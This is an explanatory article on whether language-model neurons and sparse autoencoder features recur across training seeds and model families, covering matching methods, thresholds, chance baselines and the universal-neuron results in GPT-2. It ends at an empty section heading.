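# How much of a language model's neuron and feature inventory recurs across seeds and model families

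## Neurons, features and the claim that they recur

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, and current models have billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to improve the predictions. A number called the seed determines the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, yet the models usually predict about equally well. This raises the question of whether they also use the same internal parts.

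Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have asked whether two kinds of unit recur. Neurons are part of the network itself. Features, in the sense that matters most here, come from a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network trained on the first one's internal activity. A unit recurs if another network, or another autoencoder, contains a unit that matches it under some stated rule.

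### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by adding its output.

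The neurons sit inside the feed-forward layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write such a layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here x is a normalised copy of the residual stream vector, the W's are weight matrices, the b's are constant offsets, and σ is a non-linear function applied to each entry separately. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron is one entry of the vector that σ produces. Neuron j has activation σ(w_in · x + b_in), where w_in is its input weights (row j of W_in) and b_in is the matching offset. It adds its output weights (column j of W_out) to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. We can therefore describe a neuron by the inputs that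 make it fire or by the effect it has afterwards, and two neurons in different models may match in one respect but not the other.

A neuron's index is arbitrary, because shuffling a layer's neurons together with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 12 in one model to correspond to neuron 12 in another. One can even rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The neurons of a feed-forward layer can't be rotated this way, because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this having a privileged basis. It encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Researchers therefore have reason to look for recurring neurons, but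 little reason to look for recurring coordinates of the residual stream.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron often does not correspond to a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic.

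The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, the network benefits from representing more features (here, properties of the input, such as being Korean text) than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature a direction that is not quite perpendicular to the others. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then estimates the original list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the feature directions.

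Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. Three perpendicular directions do not fit in a plane, but three directions 120 degrees apart do:

- A: (0.5, 0.87)
- B: (−1, 0)
- C: (0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with value 1, and b is zero, the hidden vector is A's direction. To recover each feature, the network takes the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If A and C are both present, each with value 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0), and the network recovers each at half its true strength. This error, called interference, matters little as long as the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If A and C each occur independently in one input out of a hundred, they occur together in one out of ten thousand.

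The first coordinate rises equally for A and C, so anyone who recorded only that coordinate would report a unit that responds to two unrelated things. The triangle's orientation is also arbitrary. If all three directions are rotated by 30 degrees, every read-out stays the same, but the first coordinate now rises only for C. Two networks could therefore store the same three features without any coordinate in one responding to the same mixture as a coordinate in the other. The example overstates the difficulty for feed-forward neurons, because their activation function removes some of this freedom to rotate. Still, a poor match between two models' neurons does not necessarily mean that the models represent different things.

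How many features a network stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. They say it is very unclear which of these results generalise to real networks.

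Polysemantic neurons may also have causes other than superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which sparse regularisation (a training penalty on activity) or noise produced them incidentally. Bricken and colleagues argue that they can arise without either. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this argument and their own failed attempts that changing the architecture would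 not yield a fully monosemantic language model, so they turned to extracting features after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The ordinary kind forces the input through a narrow middle layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has a middle layer far wider than its input, but lets only a few of the units there be active at once. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder and the decoder are

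$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The input x is a vector of activations from one place in the language model. Gao and colleagues take it from the residual stream, and Bricken and colleagues take it from the neurons of a feed-forward layer. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature. The corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ when active. Together, the decoder vectors make up the dictionary. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations.

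Reconstruction alone does not determine the features, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice. One way to impose sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds λ‖z‖₁ to the error, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all feature activations and λ is a constant the researcher has to tune. The other is TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK because the L1 penalty shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large, and because k directly fixes the number of active features. TopK also gave them better reconstructions at equal sparsity. Researchers still choose TopK to avoid shrinking the activations, as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models.

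Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features for GPT-4. Some features in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features were dead without countermeasures, while 7 percent were dead in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

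Good reconstruction does not establish that an SAE's features belong to the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with directions, yet would reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They lean towards the first view because they found similar features in different models. That inference depends on how well the features were matched, and it is complicated by the autoencoder's own training, which also starts from random weights and therefore has a seed.

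### The universality claim

The idea that separately trained networks arrive at the same units is older than today's language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained an image classifier from four random starts and paired units across the resulting networks by how closely their activations correlated. Some features formed reliably in several networks, while others had no counterpart. Groups of units also tended to span the same subspaces in different networks, even though the individual units differed. Olah and colleagues (2020) called the general claim universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit here is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They described the claim as speculative and their evidence as anecdotal. The evidence was a couple of low-level detectors, such as one for curves,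 that they had seen in several image networks. They also cautioned that correlation can mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features.

Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers who study networks by hand could compile a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing. Some researchers already rely on universality. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested claims about Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Sonnet on the open model Llama 3.1, which is informative only if the two have similar features. They assume a weak form of universality, in which features depend on the task,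 the data and the architecture, and models under similar constraints develop similar features. The strong form holds that all models necessarily converge on the same fundamental primitives. Recurrence between two models with much the same training would be consistent with either form.

It also matters at what level two networks are supposed to be alike. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four:

- Functional universality concerns behaviour, for example whether two networks make the same next-token predictions.
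- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps of a computation, for example whether every transformer that learns to sort strings learns the same sorting algorithm.
- Representational universality concerns the information that activations contain, for example whether every network represents a token's absolute position in the text.
- Implementation universality concerns individual components, for example whether different models each have a neuron that specialises in French.

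The recurrence of neurons and features involves both representation and implementation. Gurnee and colleagues place their study of neurons at the level of implementation. SAE features are harder to place because researchers pair them one by one, as they would pair components, but the features are parts of the autoencoder and describe directions in the model's representation.

### Four comparisons

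Universality is relative to what is changed, such as the seed, the amount of data or the architecture. Gurnee and colleagues varied the model's seed because they assumed this was the smallest available change, so the result would roughly bound what to expect from larger ones. Even then, few GPT-2 neurons recurred. SAE features allow an even smaller change. Four comparisons need to be kept separate because a percentage from one does not apply to another.

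The smallest change is a new SAE seed. The researcher retrains the SAE from different random weights on the same activations from the same language model, so any difference between the two dictionaries must come from the extraction. Neurons have no equivalent test because they are fixed once the model is trained.

To test a new model seed, researchers retrain the language model itself on the same data with the same architecture. They can compare the two models' neurons directly, but to compare SAE features they must train a separate autoencoder on each model. A feature without a match may therefore be missing from the second model, or the second autoencoder may have failed to find it. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that a notable share of features is specific to the particular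 SAE. Researchers therefore need to know how well two autoencoders trained on the same model agree before they attribute a low match rate to differences between models.

Switching model families, for example from GPT-2 to Llama, changes the developer, the design and the training recipe together, and often the size and the tokeniser (the rule that cuts text into tokens) as well. A missing match could therefore have many causes. Different tokenisers also make comparison harder, because correlating activations token by token requires both models to receive the same tokens. For this reason, Lan and colleagues compare only models that share a tokeniser. Their main pairs are related models such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two sizes of one research model, which differ more than two seeds of the same model would but less than models from different families.

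The remaining method of comparison is joint training, in which one autoencoder learns a shared dictionary from the activations of several models, so there are no separate dictionaries to match afterwards. A feature counts as shared if it helps reconstruct the activations of more than one model. The number of shared features may depend on how the joint training rewards sharing as well as on what the models have in common.

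## How a recurrence percentage is computed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m, changing only the SAE seed, and found that the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. Computing such a percentage requires choosing how to score the similarity of two units, how to pair units, what score counts as a match and what total to divide by. Changing any of these choices can change the percentage, even for the same networks.

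### Similarity of activations or of weights

One way to compare two units is to run both on the same text and see whether they fire together. The usual score is the Pearson correlation, which Gurnee and colleagues compute for neurons i and j as

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here v is a neuron's activation on a token, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations, and E is the average over all tokens. Suppose three neurons have activations (4, 0, 0, 0), (8, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) on the same four tokens. The first two have a correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. The first and third have a correlation of 0.58, because the third also fires on a token where the first does not.

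Correlation depends on the text used, though not on how either model's internal space is laid out. In a corpus where Korean is the only non-Latin script, a unit that fires on Korean and one that fires on any non-Latin script could correlate perfectly. Correlation also ignores what effect a unit has when it fires. Computing it for every pair of units takes a lot of computation. Gurnee and colleagues compared each of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model with every neuron in four others, which required about 39 billion correlations, each over 100 million tokens.

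The alternative is to compare weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For SAE features, researchers usually compare the decoder vectors. This requires no text, which is why *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a study of image models, uses it by default. As a check, the study also matches features by their average activation on each of 50,000 images, and this ranks the SAE methods in the same order of consistency. The agreement supports the ranking, but every percentage could change without altering the order.

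Decoder cosine does not measure when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE may learn a decoder vector in the right place while the matching encoder weights almost never put the feature in the TopK, so the feature stays inactive. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, constructed an extreme case by taking SAEs trained on image models, leaving every decoder vector where it was and shuffling the encoder weights among the features. Each feature of the original SAE then had a match in the altered copy with a decoder cosine of exactly 1. Li removed a feature's contribution from the model's activations, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the two resulting changes in the model's output. All 640 pairs failed Li's test, which required the squared difference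 between the changes to be at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

We can see why from a formula that Li gives for the same comparison made at the layer the SAE was trained on. Let c be the decoder cosine, q the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The relative error from swapping one feature for the other is

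$$1 + r^2 - 2rcq$$

If the decoder vectors are identical and the activations equally large (c = r = 1), but the activations agree only to q = 0.8, the error is 0.4, above the limit of 0.25.

Also requiring similar encoder weights removes many bad matches, but not all. At one layer of the image model DINOv2, Li found 512 pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, and 208 of them failed the output test. In two other settings, 281 of 1,338 pairs and 226 of 2,016 pairs failed. Li tested only image models, so the failure rates for language models may differ.

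Cosine also requires a shared coordinate system. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model have one, but two separately trained models generally do not. Turning the toy network's triangle of features by 90 degrees leaves its read-outs unchanged but moves feature A's direction from (0.5, 0.87) to (−0.87, 0.5), and the cosine between the old and new directions is zero. The new direction closest to the old A is that of C, at a cosine of 0.87, so matching by highest cosine would pair two different features. In hundreds of dimensions such false matches are unlikely, and the cosines would look random. The problem also occurs in real models. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that the residual streams of two transformers that differ only in their seed are related by a rotation that is statistically indistinguishable from a random one.

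Researchers comparing separate models therefore either correlate activations or first estimate a rotation that aligns the two spaces. They can also use scores such as SVCCA and RSA, which work even when one space is rotated relative to the other. These scores compare whole sets of units, so they cannot give the percentage of units that recur.

### Nearest neighbours or one-to-one pairs

With a similarity score in hand, the simplest way to pair units is to give each unit in the first network its nearest neighbour in the second. Several units may then share one partner. Suppose each dictionary has two features, with these cosines:

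| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, A1 and A2 both count as shared, so 100 percent of A's features have a match. Starting from dictionary B gives 50 percent, because A1 is the nearest neighbour of both B1 and B2, but its cosine with B2 is only 0.2.

A one-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and looks for the arrangement with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this arrangement without trying every possibility. The example has only two possible arrangements. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.05. The algorithm therefore chooses the second, and only A2 passes the threshold, so the result is 50 percent in either direction. A1 counts as unmatched even though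 it has the highest cosine in the table, because the algorithm maximises the total rather than preserving the best single pair. When features have close competitors, the count of shared features is therefore more reliable than the list of which features are shared.

Such collisions are rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and matched features by nearest neighbour, which takes less compute. When they switched to the Hungarian algorithm, the matched features were nearly the same. The number of features matched under both rules, divided by the number matched under at least one, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 percent also barely changed when they used nearest neighbours, although they consider one-to-one matching more principled. For two SAEs of the same size trained on the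 same activations, the choice between these two rules probably matters less than any of the other choices.

The amount of evidence required for a match makes a bigger difference. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict score alongside two looser ones: the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a decoder cosine above 0.7, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine, taken in both directions. For the table above, the average is 0.71, the looser share is 100 percent counted from A, and the strict share can be at most 50 percent. The 0.71 is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 71 percent of features recur.

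Other matching methods combine activations with geometry. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which matches features between layers of one model, represents each feature as a cloud of points, the 500 model activations on which it fires most strongly. It measures how far one feature's cloud would have to move to become another's. To save computation, it compares each feature only with the 25 candidates whose clouds have the nearest centres.

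Each matcher can look good by its own score, so comparing them requires an outside test. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one such benchmark, *Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an anonymous submission under review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It runs several kinds of matcher, including cosine and optimal transport, on SAEs trained from different seeds. It then tests whether removing either feature in a pair has a similar effect, and whether one feature can stand in for the other. Such tests can distinguish two matchers that give the same percentage but pair different features.

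### Where to set the threshold

Similarity is a matter of degree, so a percentage needs a cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists for calling a neuron universal. For SAE features, the usual cut-off is 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's results give it some support, since their matched pairs form two clusters, one of high similarity and one of low. But the pairs on which their encoder and decoder matchings agree have an average similarity of 0.72, so a cut-off of 0.7 does not cleanly separate good matches from bad ones.

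*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cut-off matters. It compares SAEs trained on 50 million tokens of activations from the language model Qwen3-8B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, applying Paulo and Belrose's strict rule at three cut-offs. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, and the ReLU SAE uses an L1 penalty.

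| SAE type | Shared at 0.3 | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |

The threshold changes the BatchTopK figure by a factor of four. It also changes which kind of SAE looks more reproducible, with BatchTopK ahead at 0.3 and 0.5 and ReLU ahead at 0.7. A comparison of methods at a single threshold could therefore mislead, although Gerasimov and colleagues found the same order at every threshold they tried for several SAE types on GPT-2.

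The percentages in the table measure the effect of more data, not of a new seed. The SAEs may have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs as examples from a similar comparison on another model, and two of them have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if those dictionaries had started from independent weights.

Two features with a cosine of about 0.5 can respond to different content. In one of those examples, from the 0.4 to 0.6 range, a language model described one feature as responding to medical terms and its match as responding to mathematical expressions and code. In another, from the 0.8 to 1.0 range, both features respond to comparative adjectives and adverbs. One pair per range can only illustrate the point, but Li's results also suggest that 0.7 is lenient if matched features are supposed to be interchangeable. When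 Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass the output test, the best combination was a decoder cut-off of 0.96 and an encoder cut-off of 0.71. These cut-offs predicted the wrong outcome for at most 3.4 percent of pairs in each of three further settings.

### What chance would produce

A threshold should at least be higher than the similarity that unrelated features reach by chance. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. But a nearest neighbour is the best match among many candidates, and the highest of many random cosines is well above zero, by an amount we can estimate.

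If one feature's direction is the first axis of a d-dimensional space, its cosine with a random direction is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and for large d it is approximately normally distributed. The probability that it exceeds t shrinks roughly as exp(−dt²/2).

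With N random candidates, the expected number above t is about N·exp(−dt²/2). The largest cosine should lie near the point where this number falls to one, and solving for t gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

The main SAEs of Paulo and Belrose have N = 32,768 features in a space of d = 768 dimensions. The natural logarithm of N is 10.4, so the formula gives √(20.8/768), or about 0.16, though including a factor it leaves out would lower this to about 0.15. Even the best match among all N² pairs, about a billion of them, would reach only about 0.23. Chance therefore does not explain matches at 0.7, or even at 0.3, for vectors that spread evenly through the space.

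Real decoder vectors may not be spread evenly. If they all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best random match would reach about 0.4. In Paulo and Belrose's data, even the pairs on which encoder and decoder disagree have an average similarity of 0.33, twice the random value. This could be a sign of such crowding, or those features could be weakly related.

For this reason, researchers measure chance as well as calculating it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with the score of a random dictionary. With limited training, the SAEs' reconstruction could look finished while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random level. Li ran several controls for the output test. No feature passed when Li paired it with one from an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random, or when Li shuffled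 the matches among trained features. Between 12 and 70 percent of the real matches passed, depending on the setting.

Sampling noise has little effect on the correlations. If tokens were independent, the highest correlation between a neuron and 98,304 unrelated neurons would be only about 0.0005 over 100 million tokens. Unrelated neurons can still correlate because many of them react to the same common properties of text, so Gurnee and colleagues subtract a baseline computed from randomly mixed neurons and call the result excess correlation.

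None of these baselines covers SAEs that start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect this explains why other researchers found good matches between Gemma Scope features from neighbouring layers.

### What to divide by

The 42 percent of Paulo and Belrose is a share of features, with every feature counting equally. But some features fire far more often than others, and some contribute far more to the reconstruction. Consider an invented dictionary of 1,000 features, of which 400 recur in a second SAE. Over 10,000 tokens, each recurring feature fires 100 times with an activation of 3, and each of the others fires 25 times with an activation of 1:

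| | Features | Firings | Sum of squared activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring | 400 | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| Not recurring | 600 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Recurring share | 40% | 73% | 96% |

The last column stands in for explained variance, the fraction of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

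Here x̄ is the average activation vector. Squared activations are a fair substitute for explained variance only if the features' contributions don't overlap and we ignore x̄. In a real SAE they do overlap, so the shares of individual features don't sum to the total. Researchers instead remove a group of features and measure how far explained variance falls.

All three percentages in the table are correct, but they measure different things. Anyone reusing a catalogue of features needs to know that 60 percent of its entries would be missing from another run. That number would mislead someone who wants to know whether two SAEs capture the same activity, because the missing entries account for very little of that activity.

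Real SAEs show a milder version of this gap. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent of retrained SAEs, and stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent. In their main setting, 9.8 percent of the 16,384 features are unstable. These fire on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. On average, then, about three of the 64 features that fire on each token are unstable, which is less than 5 percent of the dictionary's activity.

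But weighting by firings does not always raise the result. If two of the 600 non-recurring features in the invented example fired on every token, the recurring share of firings would drop from 73 to 53 percent. Paulo and Belrose found that a significant number of their unmatched features fire more often than the average feature that recurs in every run.

Even a simple share of features depends on which features the researcher includes. If 200 of the 1,000 features in the hypothetical example never fired and had no match, excluding them would raise the recurring share from 40 to 50 percent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less, treating them as collapsed or barely self-consistent.

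The percentage also depends on dictionary size. If an SAE with 1,000 features and one with 4,000 have 800 one-to-one matches, the matched features make up 80 percent of the smaller dictionary and 20 percent of the larger. Under one-to-one matching, the maximum for the larger dictionary is 25 percent, even if it contains every feature of the smaller one.

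## Neurons that fire on the same inputs across GPT-2 seeds

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT2-medium, labelled a to e, from a Stanford replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. The copies share an architecture and training data but started from different seeds. By the study's criterion, about one neuron in 80 in model a has counterparts in the other four that fire on the same tokens.

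### Correlating every pair of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues took their 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources. They left out padding, newlines and the marker that opens each sequence. The GPT-2 copies were trained on a different collection, OpenWebText, so the test tokens are not a sample of their training data.

Saving every activation of every neuron would take too much storage. But the Pearson correlation of two neurons with activations x and y over n tokens depends only on a few sums:

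$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\sum xy - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum y^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

Gurnee and colleagues could therefore process the text in pieces, update the sums and discard the activations. The sum of xy takes the most resources because there is a separate one for each pair of neurons.

### Excess correlation and its baseline

To correct for common properties of text that many neurons track at once, Gurnee and colleagues measure each neuron's excess correlation over randomly mixed neurons:

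$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\,(s_m - r_m)$$

For a neuron i in model a, s_m is its highest correlation with any single neuron in any layer of partner model m, and r_m is its highest correlation with any random mixture of model m's neurons. The neuron's score is s_m − r_m, averaged over the four partner models.

Gurnee and colleagues make the mixtures by multiplying V, the matrix of a layer's activations with one row per neuron, by R, a square matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. Each row of RV is a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons yields 4,096 mixtures. The multiplication roughly rotates the layer's activations, so the mixtures keep the layer's information, but none of them corresponds to a single neuron. If the neurons were an arbitrary choice of axes, neuron i would match a mixture about as well as it matches another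 neuron, and its excess correlation would be close to zero.

To see what the baseline does, suppose the neurons of one layer in model b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and one of them is an exact copy of neuron i. The best correlation between i and a single neuron in that layer is 1. The copy is only one of the 4,096 neurons in each mixture, so even the best mixture correlates with i at about 0.06. The excess over the baseline is about 0.94.

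Suppose that every neuron in model b's layer carries the same signal plus independent noise of equal variance, and that neuron i carries the signal without noise. Each single neuron then correlates with i at 0.71. Some random mixtures correlate more strongly because their weights add up the signal while the noise partly cancels. The best of 4,096 reaches about 0.96, so the excess is about −0.25. Model b represents the signal, but none of its neurons is dedicated to it.

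An older score, from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), lacks this correction. The paper studies translation and language models and ranks each neuron by its single best correlation with any neuron in any of the other models. A neuron that follows a layer-wide signal would score at least 0.71. The paper uses the ranking to find neurons that matter for a task, and its models differ in training data as well as starting weights.

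Subtracting the baseline also makes high excess correlations hard to reach. Correlations can't exceed 1, so a neuron whose average baseline is 0.5 or higher can't score above 0.5, however closely its counterparts match it. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.7 in every model and a baseline of 0.3 scores only 0.4. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no close counterpart or that mixtures match it almost as well as neurons do.

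### One to four percent of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualify, which is 1.27 percent, although the paper and its journal version both print 1.23 percent. Gurnee and colleagues also measured GPT2-small and Pythia-160M. The table below gives counts for these two models, calculated from the printed percentages.

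| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | All neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT2-small | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

Averaging a neuron's best correlations over four partner models could hide an excellent match in one model and none in the others. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best correlation in each of the four models and subtracted the lowest from the highest. In GPT2-medium, the difference averages 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. A neuron that matches well in one retrained model usually matches about as well in the others, so how well it matches depends much more on the neuron than on the pair of seeds. The low average for all neurons is weaker evidence than it looks, because neurons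 that match poorly in every model have little room to vary.

Gurnee and colleagues also counted how often the neurons in each layer of model a had their best match in each layer of the other models, and found that the best matches were concentrated at similar depths. They searched every layer equally, so accidental matches would not tend to fall at similar depths. The pattern is therefore evidence that many of the matches are real, including some among neurons that score below 0.5.

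### The statistical profile of universal neurons

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in ways that can be measured within a single model. In all three models, Gurnee and colleagues computed several statistics for each neuron and compared them with those of the other neurons in its layer. Some of these statistics describe the pre-activation, w_in · x + b_in, which the neuron passes to its activation function.

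Universal neurons typically have a large negative offset b_in. This keeps the pre-activation below zero on most tokens, so the neuron rarely fires. When it does, the pre-activation can be very high, which gives the distribution a long positive tail. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from rare extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons are close to both. A neuron with a pre-activation of −1 on 99 percent of tokens and 9 on the remaining 1 percent would have a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98.

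One would expect this pattern from a monosemantic neuron, which activates strongly when its feature is present and stays inactive otherwise. A neuron that sums many weak, unrelated influences would instead have a roughly normal distribution, as most non-universal neurons do.

Universal neurons also tend to have large input and output weights. The models were trained with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, so large weights persist only if they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are important. By contrast, neurons that fire on most tokens have low excess correlation. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and they sit mainly in the first quarter of the network.

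Part of the profile may come from the score, because rare high activations dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 10 on the same 1 percent of tokens, and unrelated activations with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the rest. Their correlation is 0.8. Two neurons with roughly normally distributed activations would need similar activations across the whole text to reach 0.8. The criterion therefore favours neurons with sharp peaks, and a score that gave more weight to ordinary tokens could select a different group.

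Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons to expect universal neurons to be monosemantic, whatever the score. First, in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the features that matter most for the loss each get their own neuron, and the same features should matter most in models trained on the same data. Second, a polysemantic neuron is unlikely to recur, because a second model would have to combine the same unrelated features in one neuron.

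Suppose two models each have 10,000 neurons, and each neuron responds to features drawn at random from the same set of 1,000. If every neuron responds to one feature, a given neuron has about ten counterparts in the other model. If every neuron responds to two features, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the chance that at least one neuron in the other model has the same pair is about 2 percent. With three features per neuron, the chance falls to 0.006 percent.

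Partial overlap does little to help two neurons reach the cut-off. If each neuron responds to two equally strong, independent features and they share one, their correlation would be 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline would then put their excess correlation below the cut-off.

### What universal neurons respond to

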